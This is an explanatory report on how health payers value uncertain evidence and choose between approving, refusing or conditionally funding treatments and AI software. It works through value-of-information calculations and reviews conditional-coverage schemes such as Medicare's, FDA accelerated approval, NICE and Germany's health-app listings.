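A buyer who follows Claxton's rule may get some deterrence without aiming for it. If the software costs £12 million, the discounted estimate exceeds the cost only when the study estimates a benefit of at least £26 million. A worthless tool, with the same chance errors and possible bias, would reach that figure about 3% of the time. But if the software cost £4 million, an estimate of just over £2 million would be enough, and worthless tools would pass more than 40% of the time. Each mistake would cost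 fairly little, but a buyer could face hundreds of them.

How strict a regulator should be therefore depends on how many worthless products would be submitted. Tetenov found that a regulator that has a prior and accounts for how its rule affects who applies should be more lenient than full deterrence requires. The two rules converge as the share of worthless proposals approaches 100%. That could justify a strict threshold for a large influx of cheap AI apps, but not for every AI product.

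Another defence of significance, that the alternatives leave more to the analyst's discretion, is harder to dismiss. Gelman, who wants to abandon the threshold, concedes that Bayesian analysis "has lots of knobs you can turn", which gives people more ways to make mistakes or cheat. A developer could pick flattering precedents and a small allowance for bias, and a hostile assessor could do the reverse. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) similarly objects that retiring significance would leave decisions to confidence intervals and ad hoc methods. A public buyer can reduce this problem by publishing its allowance for bias and the technologies it will use for comparison before it sees any claims. The discount would then be almost as predictable as a 5% threshold while still taking account of what the product costs.

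### Zero benefit and double discounts

Some assessors give an unproven benefit a value of zero. As an estimate, this amounts to being sure that the product does nothing, even though it looks cautious. If the software cost £6 million a year, an assessor who did this would turn down an expected gain of £7.3 million.

Using zero as the starting point still leaves a positive estimate. titotal starts from zero for charities and still estimates 200 lives saved for an intervention with a claimed 250. In the worked example, replacing the record's £5 million with zero would reduce the estimate from £13.3 million to £10 million. A buyer might still announce that it will ignore claims without a proper study, but as a penalty to make developers run one rather than as an estimate of the benefit.

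The opposite mistake is to correct twice for the same doubt. Suppose one official cuts the £30 million claim by 30% because the developer paid for the study. A second official, who doesn't know this, allows for sponsorship bias in the average. The estimate drops to £10.3 million, which is below the £12 million cost, so the health service refuses software it should have bought. The same thing can happen if the record consists of benefits in ordinary use, where many staff ignored the product, and the analyst then deducts separately for low use.

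GiveWell, which recommends charities, multiplies the estimated effect of deworming on income by 0.13 because the evidence depends heavily on a single experiment. titotal thinks it would be wrong to add a full correction for the optimiser's curse, since the 0.13 already accounts for the possibility that the result was lucky.

In an example from HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, officials add £66 million to a £100 million construction project to allow for optimism. They then spend £10 million to prevent a specific problem that would have cost £30 million, so they reduce the allowance to £36 million. An AI buyer could likewise shrink its allowance for bias once an independent team has repeated the developer's study.

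The Treasury used to discount costs and benefits by 6% for every year they lay in the future, a rate that in practice often included other allowances. The 2003 edition of *The Green Book* introduced the separate adjustment for optimism and cut the rate to 3.5%. At the old rate, £1 of benefit in 20 years' time counted as 31p, and at the new one it counts as 50p. If the Treasury had added the adjustment without cutting the rate, it would have corrected projects with distant benefits twice for the same optimism.

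## When should a decision-maker approve, refuse, or wait for evidence?

A buyer that has to choose today should go by its discounted estimate. But a health service can often delay a purchase, or buy now and stop later, and study results could become available in the meantime. Whether either option is worthwhile depends on the value of information, which is how much the evidence is expected to improve the decision.

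### What is evidence worth?

*Coverage with evidence development, only in research, risk sharing* (Walker, Sculpher and colleagues, 2012) compares two treatments that show where the value of evidence comes from. The new treatment is better on average, at 7.5 units of health against 7, but worse by one unit in three of the four equally likely cases. A payer that knew which case was true would use the new treatment in the one case where it is better and the old one in the other three, for an average of 8.25 units. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 0.75 units, which is more than the 0.5 units the payer expects to gain from the new treatment.

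In general, let X be the net benefit of adopting a product, after subtracting its cost. Then:

value of perfect information = E[max(0, X)] − max(0, E[X])

E is the average over all the values X might take. The first term applies to a payer that learns X before deciding, so it adopts the product when X is positive and otherwise gets zero. The second applies when the payer must decide without knowing X and can only use the average.

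Take the software from the discounting example, which the health service estimated to be worth £13.3 million a year, with a standard deviation of £8.2 million. Suppose the developer has cut its price from £12 million a year to £10 million. X now averages £3.3 million a year, with a 34% chance of being below zero. If X follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, the first term is:

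E[max(0, X)] = m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and φ is the height of the curve there. Here m/s is 0.41, so Φ is 0.66 and φ is 0.37. The first term is 3.3 × 0.66 + 8.2 × 0.37, or £5.2 million. Subtracting the £3.3 million that the service expects anyway leaves £1.9 million a year. (The totals in this example come from unrounded figures, so some last digits differ slightly from the sums shown.)

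That figure is a ceiling. However good a study is, it can't be worth more than £1.9 million for each year in which the service could act on the result. Real studies leave some doubt, so to value one, the service replaces X in the first term with the estimate it will have after the study:

value of a study = E[max(0, estimate after the study)] − max(0, E[X])

A study is worth nothing to the buyer unless it could change the decision. The service can't know the new estimate beforehand, but it can predict how far the estimate is likely to move. Suppose an independent team runs a study with a standard error of £10 million, as precise as the developer's own but without its possible bias. It would cut the variance of X from 67 to 40. The difference, 27, is the variance of the new estimate around today's £3.3 million, so its standard deviation is £5.2 million. Replacing 8.2 with 5.2 in the formula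 gives the study a value of £0.8 million a year, less than half the ceiling.

### Seven questions

Claxton and colleagues set out seven questions for a payer to answer in order. The payer can then approve the product, reject it, allow it only in research (OIR), or approve it with research (AWR).

| | Question | What the payer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the product cost-effective on average? | Whether its net benefit is above zero on current evidence |
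| 2 | Are there significant irrecoverable costs? | What the payer could not get back if it later changed its mind |
| 3 | Does more research seem worthwhile? | Whether resolving the doubt could be worth more than a study costs |
| 4 | Is the research possible with approval? (For a product that fails question 1: is it possible without approval?) | Whether, for example, patients would still join a trial |
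| 5 | Will other uncertainties resolve over time? | Coming changes in price, new rivals, and studies already under way |
| 6 | Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs? | Whether the study will finish, when, and how much doubt it will remove |
| 7 | Are the benefits of approval greater than its opportunity costs? | What people gain from early access, against the evidence and money that approval gives up |

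Question 3 is similar to question 6 but quicker to answer, because it only asks for the most a study could be worth, which is the value of perfect information. If that is less than the study's cost, the payer can skip the harder work of predicting what a real study would achieve.

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues traced 35 routes through the questions in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (2011), an earlier and longer account of the method. Twelve routes end in approval, five in AWR, seven in OIR and eleven in rejection. The table groups these routes.

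| Average net benefit | Research | No significant irrecoverable costs | Significant irrecoverable costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Not worthwhile | Approve | Approve, or reject for now if a price change or similar event may alter the decision |
| Positive | Worthwhile, and possible after approval | AWR | AWR or OIR |
| Positive | Worthwhile, but impossible after approval | Approve or OIR | Approve or OIR, with OIR more likely |
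| Negative | Not worthwhile | Reject | Reject |
| Negative | Worthwhile, and possible without approval | OIR | OIR |
| Negative | Worthwhile, but impossible without approval | AWR or reject | AWR or reject, with rejection more likely |

An irrecoverable cost is an expense or harm that remains even if the decision-maker reverses the decision. A hospital that buys AI software may be able to cancel the licence, but it can't recover what it spent on training staff and connecting the software to its patient records.

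Some irrecoverable costs are harder to see. Many treatments cost a lot at the start and take years to improve health enough to justify the expense. If the payer withdraws such a treatment because the benefit turns out not to last, it can't recover what it spent on patients already treated. Whether this should affect the decision depends partly on the illness. Someone with a long-term condition may be able to wait for a study's results, which lets the payer avoid the cost if the results are bad. But a heart attack needs immediate treatment, so the payer has to decide on the evidence it has.

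Assessors usually spread the price of equipment over its working life. This is harmless if the payer keeps the equipment that long, but it makes stopping early look cheaper than it is, because the assessor counts the remaining instalments as money saved.

### Approve, AWR or OIR?

Suppose the health service would use the software for five years. A one-year study costing £2 million would establish the software's value, and the service would drop the software if it was worth less than its price. Under OIR, so few people would use the software during the study that the service counts no benefit from that use. To keep the sums simple, this example counts a pound in year five the same as a pound today.

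If the service approves the software outright, it expects £3.3 million a year for five years, a total of £16.7 million.

Under OIR it gets nothing in the first year. It expects £5.2 million in each of the other four years, because it will use the software only if the study shows it is worth having. The total is £20.8 million, or £18.8 million after paying for the study.

Under AWR, the service also expects £3.3 million in the first year, which brings the total to £22.1 million. AWR is the best choice because the service gets the benefit and the evidence at the same time.

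Suppose the service must also spend £10 million on set-up before it can use the software widely. The value of approval falls to £6.7 million and that of AWR to £12.1 million, since both commit the £10 million on the first day. OIR lets the service decide whether to spend it after the study, with four years of use left. It should go ahead only if the software is worth more than £2.5 million a year above its price, and there is a 54% chance that it is. The average of max(0, X − 2.5) is £3.7 million a year, or £14.8 million over four years. Subtracting the cost of the study leaves £12.8 million, so OIR is now the best option.

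OIR is worth only £0.7 million more than AWR. It gives up £3.3 million in the first year but saves £4.0 million on average by avoiding set-up costs for software that isn't worth them. If set-up cost less than about £8.5 million, AWR would be better. An assessor who spread the £10 million over five years and assumed that the payments would stop if the service dropped the software would wrongly favour AWR, valuing it at £15.2 million and OIR at £13.9 million.

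With a margin this small, other assumptions can also change the answer. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time while the set-up cost stays at £10 million (all figures in £ million).

| Assumption | Approve | OIR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.7 | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| The study takes two years | 6.7 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| The study has a standard error of £10 million | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
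| The service never drops software it has approved | 6.7 | 12.8 | 4.7 |
| A better product replaces the software after two years | −3.3 | −1.0 | −3.5 |

A slow study favours AWR because waiting for the results costs more. A short product life can make every option worse than refusing. This matters for AI because a new model may replace the one studied before the service has made much use of the results. If there were no set-up cost and the software lasted only two years, outright approval would yield £6.7 million and AWR £6.5 million, so the study would cost slightly more than its results were worth.

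The figure of 4.7 for AWR is the most worrying. The study is valuable only because it could lead the service to drop bad software, so a service that never drops it has wasted £2 million. Even with no set-up cost, AWR beats OIR only if the service would drop failed software more than about 55% of the time.

Payers find it hard to reverse an approval when later evidence is disappointing. *Characterising uncertainty in the assessment of medical devices* (Rothery, Claxton and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug. Some health systems approved them on condition that doctors collected more data. The stents turned out to be much less effective relative to plain metal stents than early evidence had suggested, but in many cases doctors kept using them.

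The company may also have no reason to want the study. In an illustration by Rothery and colleagues, a manufacturer expects revenue worth 3 units of health from an approved device, and research has a one in three chance of leading the payer to withdraw it. Under AWR, research lowers the company's expected revenue from 3 units to 2. Under OIR, where the company has almost no sales until the research is done, research raises its expected revenue from zero to 2. The payer gains 2 units from the research in both cases.

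For devices that staff need time to learn, Rothery and colleagues suggest approval in a limited number of centres as a compromise. The payer then spends less on set-up and disappoints fewer users if it withdraws the device. Staff still get practice, and without that practice an early study might underrate the device. For AI software, hospitals outside the scheme could also serve as a comparison group.

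### Why a positive average is not enough

The main result of the seven questions is that a positive average net benefit is necessary for outright approval but not sufficient. The software in the example is worth more than its price on average, and there is a 66% chance that its actual value exceeds its price, but outright approval is still worse than OIR, with or without the set-up cost.

Approval may commit money that the payer can't recover, as with the set-up cost, and it may also make the study impossible. Doctors may think it unethical to assign patients at random to go without an approved treatment, patients have little reason to enrol when they can get it anyway, and the company already has its sales. If approving the software ruled out the study, AWR would not be available. With no set-up cost, the service would then choose between approval, worth £16.7 million, and OIR, worth £18.8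 million. It should withhold the software even though it expects it to be good value, because later users gain more from the evidence than the first year's users lose.

Sometimes a payer should wait even when there is nothing to study. Walker and colleagues imagine a treatment that will produce either 1 unit of health a year or −0.5, with equal probability, depending on a price that will be known in a year. Setting it up subtracts 2 units. Adopting it now and keeping it for ten years yields 0.5 units on average, while waiting a year and adopting only if the price is favourable yields 3.5. Part of the difference arises because a payer that adopts now must keep the treatment for ten years. If it could drop the treatment after a year, adopting now would yield 2.75 units, which is still less than waiting would.

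The opposite case is less common. A payer may be right to approve a product whose average net benefit is negative, as long as the approval comes with research. Claxton and colleagues set three conditions:

- The research is impossible, or much more expensive, without approval.
- Its long-term benefits exceed its cost.
- What remains after paying for it exceeds the loss from using the product in the meantime.

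Rare side effects may appear only when very large numbers of people use a product, and it can take many years to find out whether a surrogate outcome leads to better health.

Suppose the developer charged £15 million a year for the software, so the service would expect to lose £1.7 million a year by using it. Approving it outright for five years would lose £8.3 million. But if the software's value could be learned only through widespread use, AWR would be better than refusing. The service would lose £1.7 million in the first year and pay £2 million for the study. It would then gain an average of £2.5 million in each of the next four years, because it would keep the software only if it proved to be worth its price. The expected net gain over the five years would be £6.3 million.

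A set-up cost of £10 million would turn the gain from AWR into a loss of £3.7 million, and the service should then refuse. If a small study could answer the same question, OIR would yield £8.0 million and there would be no case for AWR. A developer therefore can't justify early approval just by saying that its product is promising and more data would be useful. It also has to explain why a smaller study couldn't provide the data.

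Not every payer can use all four options. Walker and colleagues classify payers by whether they can delay or reverse a decision, influence the price, and ensure that research is done. A payer that can neither delay nor reverse its decision should base it on the average estimate, since later evidence could not change it. They judged in 2012 that NICE could delay and review its decisions but had little influence over prices and limited power to ensure research. A single hospital may be able to cancel a contract for an AI scribe, but it would probably struggle to make the supplier run a trial.

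### Two heart treatments

Claxton and colleagues tested the method on enhanced external counterpulsation (EECP), a treatment for long-term angina in which inflatable cuffs squeeze the patient's legs in time with the heartbeat. An NHS research programme had commissioned an assessment of EECP, but NICE never took up the topic, so the case shows only what the method would have recommended.

EECP added £4,744 to the cost of treating a patient and produced about 0.245 extra quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). That is £19,391 per QALY, just under the £20,000 threshold that Claxton and colleagues used. The net gain was only 0.007 QALYs per patient, or 1,405 across everyone the NHS might treat over ten years.

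This average was very uncertain. The evidence came from one randomised trial, which found a better quality of life after 12 months but could not show how long the improvement would last. There was only a 43% chance that EECP was worth its cost. The average was still positive because EECP would be far better than ordinary care if it worked well, and only a little worse if it didn't. Perfect information would have been worth 9,287 QALYs, equivalent to £186 million of NHS spending, while a trial would have cost between £1.5 million and £10 million.

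EECP also had large irrecoverable costs. The machines made up £170 million of the £896 million total, and the NHS would have waited 17 years for the health gains to offset the early losses. The table shows how many QALYs each option would gain over refusing EECP, depending on how long the research took.

| Option | Research reports after 3 years | Research reports after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1,405 | 1,405 |
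| AWR | 3,982 | 2,434 |
| OIR | 7,596 | 4,012 |

"Only in research" (OIR) is the best option in both columns, and Claxton and colleagues calculated that it would beat "approval with research" (AWR) as long as the research produced results within nine years. They thought a trial would probably be impossible after approval, which would leave the NHS to choose between OIR and outright approval. Research costs do not change the ranking, since even £10 million is equivalent to only 500 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

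The company could have changed the answer by lowering its price. Rothery and colleagues analysed the same case, with research reporting after three years, and put the price of EECP at £4,347 per patient. AWR would become the best option if the price fell by 18%, and outright approval would if it fell by just over 60%. In the software example with the set-up cost, the developer would have to cut its yearly price from £10 million to about £9.5 million for AWR to be best, and to about £3.9 million for approval without a study to be best. A company with weak evidence can therefore either run a trial or charge less, although even giving the product away may not be enough if it might harm people.

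In 2004, NICE recommended clopidogrel, a drug that helps prevent blood clots, for up to 12 months alongside aspirin for patients with certain acute heart conditions. In a later analysis of that decision, Claxton and colleagues found that perfect information would have been worth 5,194 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), mostly because it was uncertain how much the drug reduced deaths. Resolving that uncertainty would have required a randomised trial, which was unlikely to be possible after approval.

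These patients could not wait for the results, so under OIR the NHS would have lost the benefit to everyone who fell ill during the trial. OIR would have produced 1,293 more QALYs than approval if the trial reported in two years, and 4,700 fewer if it took seven. The break-even point was three years. Even a one-year trial would not have justified OIR if it had only a 50% chance of being completed. Claxton and colleagues concluded that approval was probably right, even though the missing evidence was valuable.

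### Objections

One objection is that the method needs too much modelling. The clopidogrel model had 27 uncertain inputs, and few buyers of AI software could build anything like it. Claxton and colleagues reply that payers can often stop early. In another of their case studies, the asthma drug omalizumab cost £93,844 per QALY in children with severe disease. It had practically no chance of being cost-effective at that price, so a payer could reject it at the third question. They say that for other products, a normal NICE appraisal already contains most of the information needed, and NICE could leave questions 6 and 7 until research looked worthwhile.

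They acknowledge that information about future prices and rival products was surprisingly hard to find, and that reviewers would also have to check whether a company had described its uncertainty honestly, which is a bigger job than checking a single estimate. For a smaller purchase, a rough calculation like the one for the software may be enough. It shows the buyer which facts matter, such as how long the study would take and whether managers would really cancel the contract, though its answer won't be reliable to the nearest million.

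A deeper objection is that the probabilities may be invented. Nobody had measured how long the benefits of EECP lasted, so five clinical experts each placed 20 crosses on a chart to show what they thought likely, and the analysts pooled the answers with equal weight. Claxton and colleagues defend this as better than the usual approach of using a few extreme scenarios. When they replaced the experts' full answers with three scenarios and took a simple weighted average, the value of perfect information fell from 9,287 QALYs to 1,442.

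That comparison supports using the experts' full answers, but it also shows how much depends on the way analysts describe their doubt. The same is true of the software, where a developer that sounds very sure of its estimate can make a study look pointless. If the health service halved the standard deviation to £4.1 million, perfect information would be worth only about £0.5 million a year, and the £2 million study would cost slightly more than it was worth.

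A payer can test how much this matters by trying several plausible levels of doubt and seeing whether the decision changes. In the EECP case, OIR would have been 6,191 QALYs better than AWR with research results after three years, so the experts' estimates could have been fairly inaccurate without changing the choice. The software's £0.7 million margin between OIR and AWR is too small to allow for such errors.

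The hardest objection to "only in research" (OIR) decisions is that they may deny people a treatment their doctors believe is better, for the sake of people who will fall ill later. Claxton and colleagues answer that NICE already gives equal weight to patients it can't identify, such as those who lose care when it approves an expensive drug, and that future patients are just as real. People outside the study still receive standard care, so in their view OIR offers some patients a chance of something better without forcing anyone to take part.

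This is a good answer to the charge of coercion, but some patients may still die before the study reports, or become too ill to benefit, and Claxton and colleagues accept that the calculation has to include them. They also accept that OIR is unequal, because whether people can join a study may depend on where they live and how well off they are, but they argue that sufficiently valuable evidence can justify the inequality. A payer choosing OIR should therefore be confident that the study will happen and report soon.

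## Have conditional approval schemes produced the evidence they promised?

Payers and regulators have granted conditional access to treatments for about thirty years. Such schemes are generally called coverage with evidence development, whether they allow a treatment "only in research" (OIR) or grant "approval with research" (AWR). Some schemes settled whether to keep paying for a treatment within a few years. In others, patients used the treatment for more than a decade before anyone decided.

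### An operation available only in a trial

In the mid-1990s, American surgeons began treating advanced emphysema by removing the most damaged parts of the lungs so the rest could work better. One group published good results in 1996, and many hospitals adopted the surgery. According to Relias Media's *Lung-volume reduction surgery too risky for some*, Medicare, the public insurer for Americans aged 65 and over, paid for 700 operations within months. Some patients did well and others did badly, and nobody could explain why.

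The operation cost about $50,000, and some doctors warned that it could ruin Medicare's finances. Medicare decided to pay only for patients who joined a randomised trial. Two federal agencies jointly funded the trial, which ran in 18 centres. Duke Health put the planned enrolment at 4,700, but only 1,218 patients, about a quarter of that number, were randomly assigned to surgery or medical treatment.

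That was still enough to show the risks of surgery and which patients gained from it. Journal Watch's *Final Results National Emphysema Treatment Trial* (2003) gives the death rate in the first 90 days as 7.9% with surgery and 1.3% without, although by the end of the trial 26% of patients had died in each group. Researchers had already warned in 2001 about a subgroup with very poor lung function. In that subgroup, 16% of the patients who had surgery died and none of those who didn't, according to *Management of Refractory Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*. Patients did best if their emphysema was mostly in the upper lungs and they could manage little exercise, according to NHLBI's *National Emphysema Treatment Trial (NETT)*.

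Medicare announced in August 2003 that it would cover the operation for patients the trial suggested would benefit, but few of them chose it. California Healthline's *Medicare Beneficiaries, Doctors Make ‘Conservative’ Choices* reports only 458 claims between January 2004 and September 2005, at a cost of less than $10.5 million. Health economists said this vindicated the policy. Many lung surgeons thought that doctors and patients were reading the results too pessimistically and that some very ill people were missing out on an operation that could help them. The surgeons may have been right, but these patients could at least consider the death rates before deciding, which the first 700 could not do.

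### Medicare's 27 schemes

Medicare turned this approach into a formal programme in 2005. *Coverage With Evidence Development* (2022) reviews all 27 decisions Medicare had made under the programme by 2022. In four cases, Medicare judged the evidence adequate and stopped requiring more data after 4 to 12 years. In two others, it withdrew its national policy after 10 and 13 years and left regional contractors to decide whether to pay. The other 21 cases were still open.

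Missing data explains only part of this, since 20 of the 27 schemes had produced at least some public results. Most of them lacked a deadline for Medicare to review the results and a definition of success. Medicare's scheme for artificial hearts had six trials with published results, but it ended only when the manufacturer asked for a review. Catheter-based heart-valve replacement had many studies and clear questions, much like the treatments that had graduated, but its data requirement was still in place.

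Conditional coverage can fail to produce evidence when nobody has a reason to run the study, as happened with home oxygen for cluster headaches. Medicare agreed in 2011 to pay for it within approved research. Oxygen offers little commercial gain, no company or charity came forward, and Medicare gave up after ten years without a study. During those years the treatment was officially covered but practically unavailable, because there was no study to join. An only-in-research (OIR) decision that leads to no study has the same effect as a refusal, but nobody has to justify it as one.

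Data collection can also continue after its purpose is gone. For more than 12 years, hospitals that implanted defibrillators to prevent sudden death had to report to a national registry. Reporting never became part of normal care, and hospitals had a strong incentive to leave the registry once Medicare stopped requiring them to report in 2018.

Companies complain about the delay too. A white paper from AmerisourceBergen, linked to the drug company Eli Lilly, calls the programme "a black hole for many products and services". Its example is a brain scan for amyloid, the protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Medicare ended the scheme for that scan in 2023, after a decade and more than 30 published papers, and left coverage to its regional contractors. Lilly has an interest in the matter because patients need evidence of amyloid to receive the Alzheimer's drug it sells, but the 2022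 review supports the complaint about open-ended timetables.

### Cancer drugs approved early

The FDA, the American drug regulator, has run the largest AWR scheme, called accelerated approval, since 1992. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate outcome, such as a shrinking tumour, but must then run a confirmatory trial. Cancer drugs made up more than 80% of these approvals between 2010 and 2020.

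Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) reported in 2024 that 43% had shown a clinical benefit, meaning that patients lived longer or better, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. At least nine drugs therefore won regular approval without showing such a benefit. Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) reports that 41% had failed to improve survival or quality of life and 15% had no results yet. In one case the FDA granted regular approval despite a negative confirmatory trial, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*.

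*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger group of 90 cancer drug uses that the FDA approved early between 2012 and 2020. By late 2024, randomised trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and no survival gain for 30. It was still unknown whether the other 33 extended survival. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, but only 25 of those had evidence that patients lived longer.

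A drug may be useful even if a trial doesn't show that it extends survival. In slower cancers, patients often go on to other treatments that obscure differences in survival between the trial groups, and the drug may still spare them pain. Trials should then measure quality of life, but only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reported it, and 14 of those found a significant improvement.

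### The Alzheimer's antibodies

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid from the brain. Its two main trials conflicted on whether it slowed patients' decline, and none of the 11 outside advisers who voted had accepted the positive trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA relied on the fall in amyloid as a surrogate and gave the manufacturer, Biogen, until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

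Medicare then imposed a stricter condition than the FDA had. In April 2022 it decided to pay for antibodies with accelerated approval only inside randomised trials, and for those with regular approval in less restrictive studies. Patient groups objected that Medicare was overruling the regulator and denying people treatment for a disease that would worsen while they waited. But the FDA's rules let it accept a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while Medicare had to decide whether the treatment was "reasonable and necessary" for its own patients, who are often older and have more illnesses than people in trials.

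Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 without completing the trial, so the trial-only rule probably spared Medicare a large bill for a drug whose benefit was never confirmed. The rule is harder to defend for lecanemab, a similar antibody. Lecanemab received accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval that July, after a randomised trial found that it modestly slowed decline. For the roughly six months between approvals, the rule kept most Medicare patients from getting the drug. Medicare then paid for it if doctors entered their patients in a registry, but the registry has no untreated group, so it cannot easily show how much the drug is helping.

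Congress responded to the wider problem in December 2022 by letting the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug receives accelerated approval. Companies must now report progress every six months, and the FDA can use a quicker procedure to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it.

### Three British schemes

Britain's best-known scheme began in 2002. NICE had found that beta interferon and glatiramer acetate, two treatments for multiple sclerosis, cost too much for the benefit they provided. The health department agreed with the manufacturers that the NHS would pay for them anyway and follow more than 5,000 patients for ten years. If patients did worse than predicted, the companies would cut their prices.

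The first results, published in 2009, showed that patients' disability had worsened faster over two years than predicted, and faster than in a historical group of untreated Canadians. The scheme's scientific advisers considered it too early to change the prices. They had some reason for caution, because the Canadian records did not allow for patients getting better, which made untreated people look steadier than they were. Later analyses used a different Canadian group and found that the drugs slowed the worsening of disability by roughly a quarter. NICE recommended most of the drugs in 2018.

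So the drugs went from being judged worse than no treatment to being judged worthwhile, largely because the analysts changed the comparator. A randomised control group would have avoided this, but by 2002 few patients would have agreed to go without drugs that the NHS was offering to everyone eligible. The promise to cut prices also proved weak, because it depended on people agreeing that the disappointing results were final.

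England's Cancer Drugs Fund, which started in 2011, initially had no real evidence requirement. It paid for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed, and spent about £1.3 billion by 2016. NHS England did not collect the outcome data needed to tell whether patients who received the drugs lived longer. Since 2016, a drug has entered the fund only if NICE considers it plausible that the drug will prove cost-effective. The company and the NHS agree on what data to collect to resolve the doubt, and NICE reappraises the drug at the end. NICE has recommended most of the drugs it has reappraised. This may be because the fund picks promising drugs or because it is awkward to take a drug away from patients, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which.

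NICE has also applied conditional approval to AI through its early value assessments. In 2023 it allowed hospitals to use nine AI products that outline organs for radiotherapy while more evidence was gathered, provided a professional checked each outline. That year it also decided that software for spotting possible lung cancer on chest X-rays needed more research before wider use, although centres already using it could continue as part of an evaluation. In 2025 it conditionally allowed four products that help to detect fractures. NICE sensibly chose between approval with research and use only in research product by product, but these decisions are too recent to show how often the promised evidence arrives.

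### Germany's health apps

Germany's record is the most instructive for software. Since 2020 its public insurers have had to pay for approved health apps, known as DiGA, which treat conditions such as depression, obesity and back pain. The federal medical device agency, BfArM, decides on each application within three months. If a low-risk app has not yet proved its benefit, BfArM can list it provisionally. The company then has 12 months, or at most 24, to supply the proof. If it doesn't, BfArM is supposed to remove the app. Higher-risk apps must have proof from the start.

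By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps, 60 of them provisionally at first, according to the GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of Germany's public health insurers. Of those 60, BfArM had made 34 permanent and removed 16 because they had not shown a benefit, while 10 were still provisional. About a fifth of the 34 became permanent for a narrower purpose than they started with. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications (DiGAs) Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* reports that 74% of the provisional listings completed by February 2025 had become permanent. That share fell to 68% by the end of the year because seven apps failed in 2025. In October 2026 the directory held 62 apps, 50 of them permanent, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026).

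To be listed permanently, an app must show a positive effect on care, meaning a medical benefit or an improvement in care that matters to patients. BfArM appears to take this requirement seriously, given the number of apps removed.

The insurers nevertheless want to abolish provisional listing, and their case is mostly about money. A company sets its own price for the first year, whether or not it has proved anything. That price averages €544, compared with €227 after negotiation with insurers. The later price applies retrospectively from the thirteenth month, so a company whose app fails has to repay what it earned after the first year but keeps what it earned before then. For the removed apps, those first-year earnings came to almost €8 million. Refund claims worth more than €25 million for removed apps are also at risk, because nine app makers had reported insolvency by the end of 2025.

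Total spending on the apps was about €400 million, so even if insurers recovered none of that €25 million, failed apps would have cost them less than a tenth of the total. Insurers lost more through high early prices for apps in general. This is a good argument for negotiating prices sooner, but a weaker one for ending trials that have produced clear answers. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ruf nach neuen Regeln für Finanzierung digitaler Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026) reports that the AOK, a large group of insurers, demanded both in August.

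A better argument against the scheme is that companies might do less research before launch if they know conditional approval is available, as Hutton, Trueman and Henshall warned in *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2007). In Germany, only 14 of the 74 apps had proof of benefit when they entered the scheme. A company can charge as much for an unproven app in its first year as for a proven one, so it gains little by waiting for proof. But small firms may be unable to afford a trial before they have sales, in which case the scheme created evidence that would otherwise not exist.

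### Why the evidence comes late, or changes nothing

The table compares the three schemes that have reasonably complete counts. Medicare's record is slower partly because of the products it was testing. A heart device may need years to show its effect, while an insomnia app can do so in months.

| Scheme | Conditional decisions | Condition lifted | Approval or national coverage withdrawn | Still open |
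|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, 2005–2022 (*Coverage With Evidence Development*) | 27 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| FDA cancer approvals of 2012–2020, as of late 2024 (Naci and colleagues) | 90 | 51 | 16 | 23 |
| German apps, 2020–2025 (GKV-Spitzenverband) | 60 | 34 | 16 | 10 |

Many follow-up studies start late because the company already has its approval. Nearly half of the uses to which the FDA gave accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Germany's deadline helped reduce such delays for provisionally approved apps, and 50 of the 60 had received a verdict by the end of 2025, although several companies overran. American regulators can also address the problem by making a trial a precondition of approval. The studies also need funding. Healthcare Economist's summary of research on medical devices by Drummond and colleagues notes that France makes manufacturers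 fund follow-up studies and requests one in about 15% of its assessments. England and Germany use public money for device studies, and over one recent five-year period they had only 5 and 10, respectively.

Access to a treatment outside a trial can also remove patients' reason to join. The emphysema trial avoided this because Medicare paid for the surgery only within the trial. That solution is harsh, and the trial still recruited far fewer people than planned. Restricting coverage this way suits risky treatments that patients can wait for, and it would have been much harder to defend for a fast-growing cancer.

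In other schemes the study finishes but measures the wrong thing. When a cancer drug is approved because it shrinks tumours, the open question is whether patients live longer or feel better. Yet Naci and colleagues note that in more than half of accelerated approvals, the FDA also used a surrogate measure to confirm the benefit. Registries usually record only the people who received a treatment, so they have a similar problem when the question is how it compares with something else. Writing down the question before granting access helped. Three of the four Medicare schemes that ended in full coverage had specific questions, while four schemes from the programme's first two years had none. Having a question isn't sufficient, since most of the unfinished schemes had one too, but it at least helps researchers see which outcome and comparator they need.

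Finally, payers find it hard to stop covering a treatment. Hutton and colleagues describe a general consensus that withdrawing coverage is politically harder than refusing it in the first place, even when the case against the treatment is equally strong. By the time a payer considers withdrawal, patients are using the treatment, doctors have learned it and a company depends on the income. European device schemes that ended between 2014 and 2019 mostly led to unrestricted payment. That may have been justified for many of the devices, but companies have little reason to fear a bad result if a scheme almost never ends in refusal.

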